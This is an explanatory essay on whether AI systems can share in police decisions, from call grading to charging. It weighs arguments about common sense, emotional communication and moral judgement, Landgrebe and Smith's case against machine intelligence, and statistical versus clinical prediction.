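# Can AI share in police decisions? Common sense, emotion, moral judgement and the role of the officer

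## Police decisions and where AI enters them

Police forces in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer telephones, match faces, rank offenders by risk and help write documents. People disagree about how far these systems should share in police decisions. Many researchers and police bodies argue that present AI lacks common sense, cannot read or respond to emotion and cannot make moral judgements, so officers must keep the decisions that depend on those abilities. Some would give machines more of the work, and others would divide it between machines and officers. *Policing and AI*, a report from the Police Foundation, a British think tank, asks which decisions "ought to be reserved for human beings". It mentions two candidates, whether to investigate a crime and whether to charge a suspect, but police make many other decisions before they reach either one.

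### From the call to the charge

In a hypothetical case, a woman calls the police late at night to report a car drifting from lane to lane on a main road.

Someone has to grade each emergency call by deciding how urgent it is and whom to send. Ramos, in *Governing AI in emergency communications*, describes a routine that has hardly changed in American control rooms since the 1980s. A person answers, enters the information into a system, sets a priority and dispatches an officer. The information is often poor because the caller may be upset or mistaken. To a caller, for example, a drunk driver looks much like an exhausted one.

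AI has come into this work through the non-emergency line. In Norfolk, Virginia, an AI telephone system that went live in late September 2026 explains how to file a police report or complain about a neighbour's overgrown grass, and transfers any call that needs police or firefighters to a person. WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026) reports that human staff now handle about a third fewer non-emergency calls. The police in Halton, Ontario, run a similar program, according to CityNews' *Halton police embrace AI in hiring, training 911 call takers* (2026), and *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes one named Ashley in Boulder. In Norfolk and Halton, people still answer 911 calls. But a program that must transfer urgent calls has to identify them first, so it already does some of the grading. It also has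 to recognise speech accurately. PROBabLE Futures' *LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy brief from a British research project, argues that tests of such software must reflect real conditions. A participant who worked on transcription lists regional accents, shouting, whispering, several speakers at once, background noise and the speaker's emotional state among them.

An officer finds the car. She has to identify the driver, but the number plate gives her only the registered keeper, who may be someone else. She also has to decide whether the caller's report and what she has seen together justify a stop, and she stops the car.

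The officer tells the driver twice to switch off the engine, but he sits there without answering. He may be drunk, deaf, too frightened to move, or defying her. He may also be diabetic, with blood sugar so low that he is confused and seems drunk. A breath test suits a drunk driver, a written note a deaf one, and sugar and an ambulance a diabetic one. Shouting helps none of them and could make a frightened man worse. Waiting is also risky, because she cannot see his hands well in the dark.

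She now has to decide in quick succession whether to try to calm him and how, whether to search him or the car and for what, and whether to use force, which could be anything from a hand on his arm to a weapon. If she suspects an offence, she also decides whether to arrest him. A later decision is whether to prosecute him or divert him, which means dealing with the matter outside the criminal courts, perhaps with a warning or a referral to treatment. A police officer or a prosecutor then decides the charge.

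An AI would have much more information to work with in some of these decisions than in others. Whoever decides on the charge may have days and a written file, while the officer beside the car has seconds, and almost nothing she knows about the driver is written down.

### Discretion and the National Decision Model

The rule book does not settle most of this. Discretion is an officer's lawful freedom to choose whether and how to act, including the freedom not to enforce a rule. If the driver turns out to be sober and deaf, with a broken tail light, the officer can advise him to replace the bulb and let him go. Lord Scarman, the judge who reported to the British parliament on the Brixton disorders of 1981, called discretion "the art of suiting action to circumstance". Sampson, formerly Britain's commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, takes up the phrase in *Should police AI have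 discretion?* and observes that the most intrusive police powers are discretionary and could hardly be otherwise.

Sampson also distinguishes fitting action to circumstances from exercising power over people. Software that allocates patrols to incidents does only the first, whereas an officer who stops or searches someone does both. When software could only advise, nobody needed to ask whether a tool made a decision or supported it. That question now arises because AI systems can make the decision themselves. Decision support here means a system that gives a score, match, summary or recommendation to a person who then decides.

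Police in the United Kingdom learn one model for decisions of every kind. Boulton (2025), in *Guiding police decisions or falling short?*, traces it to 2008, when the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Ronnie Flanagan, criticised the police for growing averse to risk. The project that followed led two chief constables to develop a general model, which in January 2011 replaced an older one for conflict situations. In its present form, the College of Policing's *National decision model* (2013), which the College last updated in January 2024, has six elements. The Code of Ethics stands at the centre, and the other five form a cycle around it:

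- Gather information. What is happening, and what do I not know?
- Assess threat and risk, and form a working strategy. How probable is harm, how serious would it be, and is this a matter for the police alone?
- Consider powers and policy. Which laws and guidance apply?
- Identify options and contingencies. What could resolve this with the lowest risk of harm, and what if it goes wrong?
- Take action and review what happened. If the incident continues, go round again.

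At the roadside, the officer who asks herself what she does not know has slowed down enough to consider that the person may be deaf. Under the model, she may also act outside policy if she has a good rationale, and she should be able to explain the decision to the public afterwards. The College of Policing acknowledges that officers often work from incomplete or contradictory information, and that some of the people they deal with try to mislead them.

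Whether the model improves decisions is unknown. Boulton reviewed the research and found little that tests this. In one of her own studies, 26 detectives worked through a simulated investigation of a child's sudden death, and none cited the model as an influence. In another, firearms officers described real armed confrontations and did not mention it either. In the studies she reviewed, some officers recognised the model's elements only in hindsight, or used it afterwards to make a decision defensible. These findings suggest that in fast incidents officers rely more on intuition from experience than on the six elements. The model may still be useful, since people can apply a habit without naming it.

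*On the decision-making framework for policing* (Halford, 2024) proposes a framework that allows for this. It combines three accounts of how people decide: heuristic (by rules of thumb), naturalistic (by recognising a situation from experience) and rational (by comparing options). Halford treats these as points on a continuum that an officer can move along, and sorts police decisions into ten types: routine, tactical, operational, crisis, investigative, ethical, interpersonal, administrative, managerial and strategic. Each type has its own easily remembered prompts. The silent driver would fall under at least three types within the same minute: crisis, interpersonal and ethical. Halford acknowledges that the framework is theoretical and that nobody has yet tested it against the national model.

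Both frameworks consist of steps and questions without right answers, which makes it difficult to compare officers with machines. Completing every step would not show that a machine decides well, and no one has shown that officers who complete the steps decide well either.

### Three disputed abilities

The College's questions show where the disputed abilities are needed. Answering "What is happening?" takes common sense, the everyday knowledge of things, people and situations that lets someone see what is going on and which details matter. An officer with common sense who notices a hearing aid, or a glucose meter on the passenger seat, knows at once that it changes the encounter, though no procedure told her to look for it.

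Emotional communication means recognising what another person feels and responding in a way that improves the exchange. The College's ethical principles include something similar under the heading of respect and empathy. Emotional communication requires both recognition and response, so an officer who sees that the driver is terrified but keeps shouting has done only the first.

Moral judgement is deciding what ought to be done when values or duties conflict, for reasons one can defend. The officer has a duty to protect other road users from a man who may be unfit to drive, and a duty not to drag him out of his car if he is sick. Knowing the facts reduces that conflict but does not always remove it.

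### Four kinds of system

Police use, or are close to using, four kinds of AI system. How much common sense, emotion and moral judgement each one needs depends less on its design than on what people let it decide.

Scoring models use past records to calculate how likely an event is. Karanasios (2026) reports in *Will AI tools make better police officers?* that Avon and Somerset Police use Qlik Sense, a data-analysis product, to monitor how likely people are to offend or reoffend. Calculating the score takes none of the three abilities. Acting on it takes common sense, because the records may lack a decisive fact, such as that the man broke his back last year. It also takes moral judgement, because somebody has to decide how many harmless people the police may trouble for each dangerous person they find. Emotional communication is needed only once an officer meets the person.

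Recognition systems match or classify what a camera or microphone picks up. Karanasios counts seven forces in England and Wales that have live facial recognition vans, which compare the faces of passers-by with a list of people the police are looking for. Here too, the software calculates the match, and someone must use common sense to decide what it justifies. This group also includes emotion recognition software, which infers a person's feelings from their face, voice, body or words. Emotional communication involves both recognising feelings and responding to them, and this software attempts only the recognition.

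A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text, and often images, that produces answers in ordinary language. West Midlands Police used one such assistant, Microsoft Copilot, when preparing their decision to keep fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. Copilot's output referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place, and Karanasios recounts that senior officers repeated false material from the output in safety meetings and in evidence to members of parliament. A language model can attempt almost any task that people can put into words, so the abilities it needs depend on the task. Summarising a witness statement well takes common sense. Answering the woman who reported the car also takes emotional communication if she is frightened, and advising on whether to charge or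 divert the driver takes moral judgement.

Robots sense and move in the physical world. Khaleej Times' *Dubai Police drones can reach emergency scenes before patrols* (2026) describes drones that can fly automatically to incidents that no fixed camera covers, so officers can see the scene before a patrol arrives. A drone that only films needs very little of the three abilities, but a robot that walked up to the silent driver would need all of them at once. Several Chinese cities have put humanoid robots on patrol. In *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) call their present use largely symbolic but expect that to change quickly. They showed simulated videos of two such robots to 1,194 Chinese officers, who preferred the one for surveillance and investigation to the one for public relations and community policing. Chen and colleagues had predicted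 this, reasoning that officers see themselves mainly as crime fighters. The preference could also reflect a belief that contact with the public is harder to hand over to a robot, and the preference alone does not show which explanation is right.

### In, on and out of the loop

Dechesne, Dignum and colleagues (2019) argued in *AI & Ethics at the Police*, a white paper for the Dutch police, that autonomy depends on what people allow a system to do without human oversight, and is not built into the system. Three terms are usually used to describe the level of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make the decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it in time.

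In the Maccabi case, Copilot's output went to officers who made the decision, so humans were in the loop. Dubai's drones come close to having a human on the loop, since they launch by themselves and officers watch the pictures. Norfolk's telephone system answers questions about storm shelters without an operator's approval, so the operator is out of the loop unless the caller asks for one. Where the law does not require a person at a given point, the police force chooses among these arrangements.

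After interviewing people who work with police data, researchers at IZEW, the University of Tübingen's centre for ethics in the sciences and humanities, began to speak of "humans in the loops", because many people make decisions in criminal justice processes that partly overlap. If software wrongly labels the drifting car as stolen, the dispatcher may pass the label on, and the officer may walk up to a sick man expecting a thief, even though there was a human in every loop.

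### The argument and three answers to it

The argument for keeping these decisions with officers has three premises:

1. Present AI systems lack common sense.
2. They cannot carry on emotional communication.
3. They cannot make moral judgements.

From these it concludes that officers must keep the decisions that depend on any of the three abilities.

Dechesne and colleagues explicitly stated the premise about common sense in 2019. One of their examples was a program that paused a video game to avoid losing points for dying. This was fair evidence about AI systems at the time, but it can't establish what systems in 2026 can do.

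Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion requires three more things to be true. Officers must have these abilities to a greater degree than machines do, even when working in the dark and in a hurry. An officer who has the final say must also use it, which the officers who relied on Copilot failed to do. And a decision that requires common sense from a person must also require it from a machine. This is not always the case, since a breath-testing device measures the alcohol in a driver's breath without common sense. But the device would not help an officer decide whether the driver needs a breath test or sugar.

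People who write about policing give three broad answers to whether AI can share in police decisions. The forensic psychologist Brandon May thinks machines cannot do this work. He tells Gibbons, in *Investigations take intuition, experience and knowledge which AI intrinsically doesn't have*, that investigative interviewing needs intuition, emotional intelligence and judgement. *Robocops to the Rescue?* (Hamilton and Shackelford, 2025) and the later *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026) argue that machines should do more of it, because fewer face-to-face encounters leave less room for misconduct and robots might be more objective. Two other sources favour sharing the work. The National Police Chiefs' Council's covenant on AI requires it to support human judgement and not replace it. *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*,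 a study of police emergency call handlers, would first establish which parts of their thinking produce good decisions and then choose where AI should help.

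## The case that machines cannot make police judgements

Some people who would keep machines out of police decisions object only to present systems, while others think no machine will ever be good enough. *Why police robots will not become human-like*, a 2026 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, takes the second view. It argues that nobody can fix the meaning of an encounter in advance, that a system can use language fluently without understanding it, and that more data does not tell a system which details matter. It also argues that legal rules do not settle how to apply them, and that consistency is not the same as fairness. The driver who sits in his car and does not answer is a useful test of each claim.

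The officer cannot look up what the driver's silence means, because the meaning depends partly on what she does next. If she taps on the window and he turns with a start, he probably had not heard her. If she shouts and he freezes, he may now be afraid because she shouted. Jobst Landgrebe, founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, give a general account of this in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They point out that a speaker watches the other person's face and gestures, listens to the reply, and then adjusts both what she says and what she is trying to achieve. The officer may set out to catch a drunk driver and end up trying to keep a diabetic alive, and a machine given the first task would have to discover that it was the wrong one.

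A language model could ask the driver at the car window, in several languages, whether he is unwell, but it may not need any grasp of what illness is to do so. The best-known argument of this kind is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for matching symbols, and his written answers are so good that people outside the room take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle accepted that a machine could give good answers but denied that it would understand them. This is a weak objection to a police robot, since a diabetic who gets sugar in time is just as well off if the robot understood nothing. Landgrebe and Smith say they go further than Searle, because they deny that a machine could keep giving good answers in open conversation. If they are right, this limit could affect whether the driver gets help.

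Legal rules also leave some judgements to the officer. A rule that lets police search someone on reasonable suspicion does not specify whether a shaking hand is enough. A second rule could cover shaking hands, but an officer would still have to judge whether this hand is shaking from guilt or from cold, and a third rule would leave a similar question open. Officers learn what is enough by working beside other officers and from what supervisors and courts accept, none of which is written in the rule.

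A machine can be consistent without being fair. If a robot gives every driver two orders and then forces the car door open, it treats a deaf man the same as a defiant one. Consistency still has some value, because a driver can fairly complain if officers drag him out and wave on a richer man in the same state. The difference between consistency and fairness therefore doesn't settle whether a consistent machine would be less fair than an inconsistent officer.

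### The problem of relevance

The claim about data has the longest history. A camera beside the car could record the glucose meter on the passenger seat, but it would also record the coins in the tray, the song on the radio, the mud on the mats and thousands of other things. Nothing in the recording indicates that the meter matters more than the rest.

Computer scientists first met this difficulty in logic, where John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the frame problem in 1969. They wanted a program to reason about the results of actions. When a robot moves a box, the program has to infer that the box is somewhere else, but also that the walls are the same colour, the door is still shut and nearly everything else is unchanged. Stating each non-change separately takes a huge number of statements. Philosophers later used the name for the wider problem of how anyone works out which of their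 beliefs an event affects without checking them all.

In 1984 Daniel Dennett told a story about the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter. A robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb sit on the same wagon. It pulls the wagon out, and the bomb comes too. The designers build another robot that works through the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes while it is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They tell their next robot to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room identifying thousands of consequences to ignore until its bomb explodes as well.

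Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that adding another rule would not solve this problem, because a rule about what is relevant needs another rule to determine when it applies, and so on. On his account, people avoid this regress because they never start from neutral facts. A person has a body, needs and skills, and is already in the middle of doing something, so some things stand out to her and the rest stay in the background. An officer who has treated a diabetic before may notice the meter before she has thought about it.

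Dreyfus aimed this argument at programs that engineers built from explicit facts and rules. Engineers don't write rules of relevance for a language model. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts text well, and in the process the model learns much of what people treat as relevant. If given a written account of a confused driver with a glucose meter beside him, a current model would probably suggest low blood sugar as a cause. This is some evidence that a machine can learn what is relevant without being given rules for it.

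A follower of Dreyfus could reasonably reply that the person who wrote the account had already picked out the meter. At the roadside, a machine would have to do that itself from what its cameras and microphones took in, with no stake in the outcome. How well current systems manage this is an empirical question that an argument from 1972 cannot settle.

### Conversation as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith have a reason for saying "never" that does not depend on how engineers build the program. Their target is artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The reasoning in the 2019 paper goes like this:

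1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model.
2. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of how people behave in conversation.
3. So no program can converse as people do.
4. A machine that cannot do that does not have general intelligence.

The argument depends mainly on its second step, for which Landgrebe and Smith give three grounds. First, conversation does not meet the conditions that any known type of mathematical model requires. Second, it varies as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough data to train on. Third, the words alone do not settle what a speaker means, because so much goes unsaid. The silent driver is an extreme example of the third, since he has said nothing.

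One of the missing conditions is the Markov property, which means that the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. Conversation lacks it, since the driver may be reacting to something the officer said five minutes ago, or to what a different officer did to him last year. This is less of an obstacle than it was in 2019, because a language model takes in thousands of earlier words before it produces the next one. Both the model and the officer at the car window would still lack information about last year's encounter unless somebody provided it.

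Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (first edition 2022), apply the argument to human intelligence as a whole. In their technical sense of "complex", a complex system, such as an organism or the weather, takes in energy and never settles, its parts change what they do, and its boundary with its surroundings moves. A clock is complicated but not complex, because its parts keep their roles and equations can describe it without reference to the rest of the world. Science can model part of a complex system for a limited purpose, but Landgrebe and Smith hold that it cannot model the whole well enough to reproduce what the system does.

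Landgrebe and Smith (2026) rest their formal argument mainly on ergodicity in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a reply to their critics. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has £100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = £90. Over a long run her money shrinks by about 5 per cent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. A few enormous winners keep the average high while almost everyone else goes broke, so a player can learn very little about her own future from the average.

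The connection with AI is through training. Training looks for a function *f* that keeps the average error on *n* past examples small:

(1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is an input, *y*ᵢ the right answer to it, and ℓ the penalty for getting it wrong. If the average error on past cases is small, we can expect a small error on future cases only if they come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour keeps producing cases from a new distribution, so excellent results in training don't guarantee good results on later cases.

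This argument has two weaknesses. The gamble is non-ergodic, but its odds never change and anyone can calculate how it will behave, so non-ergodicity alone does not put a process beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith concede this when they say that the simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. Their case therefore depends on the lack of patterns, but traffic stops have plenty of them. Most drivers who smell of drink and slur their words have been drinking. The diabetic can mislead a machine because he shows the same signs without having been drinking.

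The other weakness is that "impossible" doesn't follow from "no guarantee". An officer who transfers from a village to a city centre has no guarantee that her experience will carry over, and some of it won't, but people don't conclude that she can never police the city.

### Does the argument prove too much?

An officer can cope in a city without a mathematical model of it, which is a problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. If dealing with a complex system required a full model of it, officers could not deal with drivers. And if a rough grasp is enough for officers, it's hard to see why a machine must have a complete one.

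Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain does something other than modelling. They write that it can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and this is what they mean by intelligence. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that adequate responses do not have to come from an adequate model of the situation. They still have to show why a program could not arrive at such responses too. They would say that a program is only a mathematical model. But a program that selects what to try next, and then checks what happened, is a model of how to respond and need not be a model of the driver.

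Meteorologists similarly can't predict every gust in a storm, but their approximate forecasts are good enough to tell people when to leave town. How accurate an approximation must be depends on the task and the consequences of a mistake. A purely mathematical argument can't establish the accuracy needed for a roadside stop.

Another objection comes from physics. The brain is a physical system, and according to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, so nothing in principle prevents a computer from doing what a brain does. (The physicist David Deutsch, who proposed the principle in 1985, had a quantum computer in mind.) Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture. They add that applying it to a brain would require specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with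 which they exchange energy. They also argue that even a perfect simulation would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it could not forecast an open environment.

Their point about the particles is strong against anyone who hopes to copy a particular person. Their point about forecasting doesn't seem to show that a machine couldn't do the job. A perfect copy of a good officer's brain, in a working body, could not forecast what the driver will do, but neither can the officer, and the copy would be as good at the job as she is. Building a capable machine also doesn't require copying anybody. Engineers would only need a system that does what officers in general do, and the difficulty of duplicating one brain is little evidence of how hard that is.

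### Language models as a counterexample

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that their three obstacles to training a machine to hold a convincing human conversation were insurmountable. They cited Siri and Alexa as the state of the art and said nobody had come close to emulating dialogue. Language models have since learned from text to converse on almost any subject, without anyone first supplying a theory of conversation. An anonymous reviewer of the book made this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023). The reviewer thought the models had mastered syntax and were making progress with meaning, though pragmatics, the use of language in context, "may or may not be on the way". The reviewer also saw some merit in the argument from complexity, but thought the conclusions were much stronger than the premises supported.

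Landgrebe and Smith now describe language models as partial models of a complex system, good for things like mostly correct syntax. That understates what the models can do, since people use them to draft contracts and debug programs. Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence that the models can do more. Test questions leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memory more than ability. When one model grades another, it tends to give longer answers higher marks, and citations and formatting tend to influence the marks too. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found that 59.4 per cent had serious flaws. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the solutions from memory.

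Memorised solutions support the argument that machines cannot make police judgements. The flawed tests support it less than Landgrebe and Smith suggest, because some rejected correct programs, which makes a model look worse than it is. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a broken test does not show that an ability is missing, and that models are still improving, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination.

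Language models have disproved the 2019 claim as worded, at least if "convincing" has its usual meaning. They have not disproved the claim that machines will fail in situations unlike anything in their training. Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with fresh material, which developers cannot train on or tune towards, will show that machines do not cope with what is new to them. For policing, this claim is better than the mathematical one because people can check it. The evidence on common sense, emotion and moral judgement in current systems comes from tests of roughly this kind.

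One part of Landgrebe and Smith's case is harder to check. They say that much of human intelligence is practical and unconscious, and that nobody could ever collect training data for it. Police work seems to depend heavily on this kind of intelligence, and some of what guided the firearms officers in Boulton's research may be impossible to write down. Robots can learn some skills that nobody can put into words, such as keeping their balance, by practising thousands of times in a simulator. But a robot learning to calm frightened drivers would need a realistic simulated driver, since practising on real ones would be cruel, and Landgrebe and Smith dispute that anyone can build one.

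### "Never" and "not yet"

Landgrebe and Smith have not always meant the same thing by "never". In 2019 they said that the necessary models lay beyond what was possible "given our current mathematics". In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus, and that he and Landgrebe did not expect one. Such a revolution is unlikely but not impossible. By 2026 they called their thesis universal and added that they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required. This last claim is about the limits of future mathematicians, and no theorem in their paper establishes it.

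People who study policing disagree just as sharply about the future. In *'Robocops' could patrol Britain's streets within three years, police experts say*, Elliott reports on a talk by Ivan Sun, a professor of criminal justice at the University of Delaware. Sun expects humanoid officers on full patrol in China within three to five years, with Britain and other western countries soon after. He talks about robots that use force, take part in high-speed chases and run after a suspect for five miles without tiring, and he expects them to detect weapons on people from 100 metres away. Nearly all of these abilities depend on strength, speed or sensing. A robot could have them all and still be unable to interpret a man's refusal to answer, so Sun could be right about patrols even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about judgement.

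If a system fails today, the difference between "never" and "not yet" doesn't matter to a police force deciding what to buy this year, but it does affect what should happen afterwards. A legislature can write a permanent limit into law and never review it, whereas a rule based on the limits of present systems needs a fresh test with each new generation of machines, and the answer may change for one task long before it changes for another. Given the gaps in the mathematical argument, retesting seems much the safer policy.

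Another argument that machines can never take the officer's role does not depend on how clever they become. In an article on joint action between people and robots, the philosopher Miller separates institutional authority from causal control. An operator who switches a robot off controls it, whereas a sergeant who orders a constable to stand back has authority over her, and the constable can recognise a duty to obey the order or to refuse it. Miller argues that if authority does not apply to robots, they cannot hold an institutional role in any deep sense. He adds that the rights and duties of such roles often depend on moral ones, so a robot that is not a moral agent faces a barrier there as well. On this view, a machine might do everything a constable does and still not be a constable. Whether machines can act for moral reasons, and how much that matters to the person they stop, are separate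 disputes.

### Robots that act alone and systems that advise

None of these arguments rules out every police robot. Landgrebe and Smith accepted in 2019 that narrow AI can be useful in restricted settings. They wrote that machine learning works best when people handle the same kind of material repeatedly, there are plenty of examples, and each example comes with the decision a person made, as in filtering junk email. Reading number plates fits that description very well. Grading emergency calls fits it in part, since control rooms keep records of past calls and the grades people gave them, but callers do not always describe what is actually happening. Dealing with the silent driver hardly fits it at all.

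Police forces have mostly left these judgements to people. The New York City Police Department's policy *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) covers Digidog, PackBot and Avatar, which officers steer from a distance. The officer supplies the common sense, and the robot goes where it would be dangerous for her to go. Hangzhou in China allows its machines somewhat more. *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) reports that the city put 15 humanoid robots on traffic duty in May. They direct cars and spot violations, while human officers do the enforcing. Elliott, writing about Chinese traffic robots in general, says they issue warnings and fines. Fining a cyclist for riding on the pavement takes more than spotting the violation, because the cyclist may have swerved there to avoid a lorry.

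The case against machines is much weaker when a system only advises, because the system does not have to handle the whole encounter and a person can add what it lacks. Landgrebe and Smith grant this in a footnote to their own example, where they say that language models are "very effective and efficient" in software engineering if people carefully review the output.

But some of the difficulty remains, because advice also involves deciding what matters. Landgrebe and Smith similarly argued that a machine processing insurance claims or loan applications needs no conversation, but must understand exactly what the documents mean if it is to make as few errors as people do. Suppose a system condenses the officer's video and notes into a page for the prosecutor and leaves out the glucose meter. The prosecutor still makes the decision herself, with care, but about a driver who seems to have been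 drunk. Iannacci and Karanasios (2026) call a vigilant human in every AI loop a non-negotiable safeguard, but the prosecutor's vigilance will not help this driver unless she goes back to the video.

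## The case for giving machines more of the decision, and the case for sharing it

People who want to give machines more of the decision think human judgement is the weaker part of policing, because it differs between officers, gets worse with tiredness and carries prejudice. An officer at the end of a night shift can leave the glucose meter out of her notes, just as a program can leave it out of a summary. Another officer might never have noticed the meter, and a third might have decided that the driver was drunk because of how he was dressed. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts at any hour, and an auditor can check it line by line.

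### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists made this case long before police forces had AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do: clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the information and forms a judgement, and statistical prediction, in which someone enters the information into a formula or table based on past cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both on the same question, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, statistical prediction did about as well as the experts or better.

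Some of the formulas were very simple. In a 1928 study of parole in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner a point for every favourable factor on a list of 21 and added up the points.

In 1979 another American psychologist, Robyn Dawes, examined how crude a formula could be and still work. A linear model adds up weighted facts:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* is a fact about the case, measured on a common scale, and each *w* is the weight given to that fact. Statisticians normally calculate the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes studied what he called improper models, whose weights are chosen in some other way. Some gave every fact the same weight. Others used random weights, but each fact still counted in the right direction. In his examples, even the random models predicted better on average than the human judges, and equal weights did better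 still.

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts matter and bad at combining them. One reason is that they are inconsistent. Suppose an officer grades the urgency of a set of emergency calls, then grades them again a month later without recognising them. If the two sets of grades correlate at 0.64 and her inconsistency is random, her grades cannot correlate with the true urgency above √0.64 = 0.8, however much she knows. A formula always gives the same call the same grade, so this limit does not apply to it.

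These results support some uses of machines in policing much better than others. They concern predictions that someone can later check, made from facts already selected and recorded. A reoffending score fits that description well, but the case of the silent driver fits it badly. The results also concern formulas that anyone can audit by hand. Nobody can audit a large language model that way, and it may give different answers when asked the same question twice.

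A more elaborate formula does not always outperform people either. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (2021), an article on automation in policing and justice, cites a 2018 comparison involving COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. How officers compare with models has to be measured separately.

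### Replacing the encounter

Meehl and Dawes wanted formulas to replace a judgement, but Hamilton and Shackelford would sometimes replace the whole meeting between officer and citizen. They begin with Dexter Reed, whom Chicago police stopped in March 2024 for not wearing a seat belt, according to a lawyer. Reed shot an officer in the forearm, and the police fired as many as 96 bullets in 46 seconds and killed him. Hamilton and Shackelford say that traffic contacts account for most face-to-face confrontations between Americans and the police, and that there were nearly 54 million encounters in 2020.

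They propose handling some of these at a distance. In South Korea, staff at a traffic centre identify violations using cameras and number plate readers, so a driver without a seat belt need not meet an officer. Hamilton and Shackelford define "robocops" broadly enough to include drones. In one of their examples, from Mountain View, California, residents reported a man brandishing a knife. Drone video showed no visible weapon on him, and the police dealt with him without force.

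The argument for fewer encounters is a good one for stops whose only purpose is a penalty, because an officer who never walks up to the car cannot shoot the driver. A camera and a posted fine can replace these stops with very little machine intelligence. But some drivers need to be stopped immediately, such as a diabetic whose car is drifting across a main road. An officer can also choose to tell a driver to replace a bulb and let him go, which a camera cannot, so fewer encounters could mean more fines.

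Hamilton and Shackelford cite Yana Welinder, a fellow at Stanford, who thinks police robots could also reduce the use of deadly force. A robot sent in place of an officer has no life to protect, so nobody needs to shoot a suspect to defend it. But police can use robots to kill. In 2016, Dallas officers attached a pound of explosive to one, steered it towards a sniper and killed him. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, warned that San Francisco's policy of allowing armed robots would erode trust in the police.

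Hamilton and Shackelford's other argument, that robots are more objective, is weaker. They write of an "inherent technological objectivity" that could improve police ethics under proper management. But they also treat racial bias in algorithms as a serious risk and recommend 25 topics for a model regulation. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* also describes the promise of objectivity, warns of new forms of abuse, and proposes rules based on responsible use, accountability and openness. If robots need this much regulation to be fair, it is hard to call their objectivity inherent. The cameras in South Korea and the drone in California show that police can work at a distance, but neither example includes data on misconduct before and after.

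### Retail and wholesale bias

A biased machine can repeat its error wherever police use it. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* calls the prejudice of individual officials "retail bias" and the bias of an automated system "wholesale bias". In its example, a caseworker who unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows handles 12 cases a day for 250 days a year, or 3,000 people. If an organisation with 30 offices, and 10 caseworkers in each, made everyone use software with the same bias, it could affect 900,000 people a year. Someone who distrusts one caseworker might manage to see another, but would face the same software whichever caseworker they saw.

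The comparison is a little unfair to the software, because the other 299 caseworkers presumably have biases of their own. If one dislikes symmetrical eyebrows and another dislikes beards, a man who loses in one office may win in the next, whereas the same people lose every time with the software. But officers do not acquire their prejudices independently. If most of a force is suspicious of young black men, those men already meet the same bias at stop after stop, so software that repeats it would change less than the eyebrow example suggests.

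A system can also do more harm as it grows, even if its accuracy stays the same. If a fingerprint system wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of records, a search of a million records gives about 1,000 false matches. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* applies the same rate to a European border database, projected in the paper to cover 295 million people, and gets about 295,000 false matches. Police who learned to trust fingerprint matches when comparing prints from a few suspects may trust them too much when searching a database of millions.

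Supporters of machines reply that one system is easier to correct than many people. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who had studied bias in employers and health-care software, made this argument in the *New York Times* in 2019. To find out whether an officer treats black drivers differently, a researcher needs many stops, no two of which are quite alike. With a scoring model, she can change one detail in a record, run the model again and see whether the score changes. If it does, the developers can change the model for every office at once, while retraining 300 caseworkers would take much longer and might not work.

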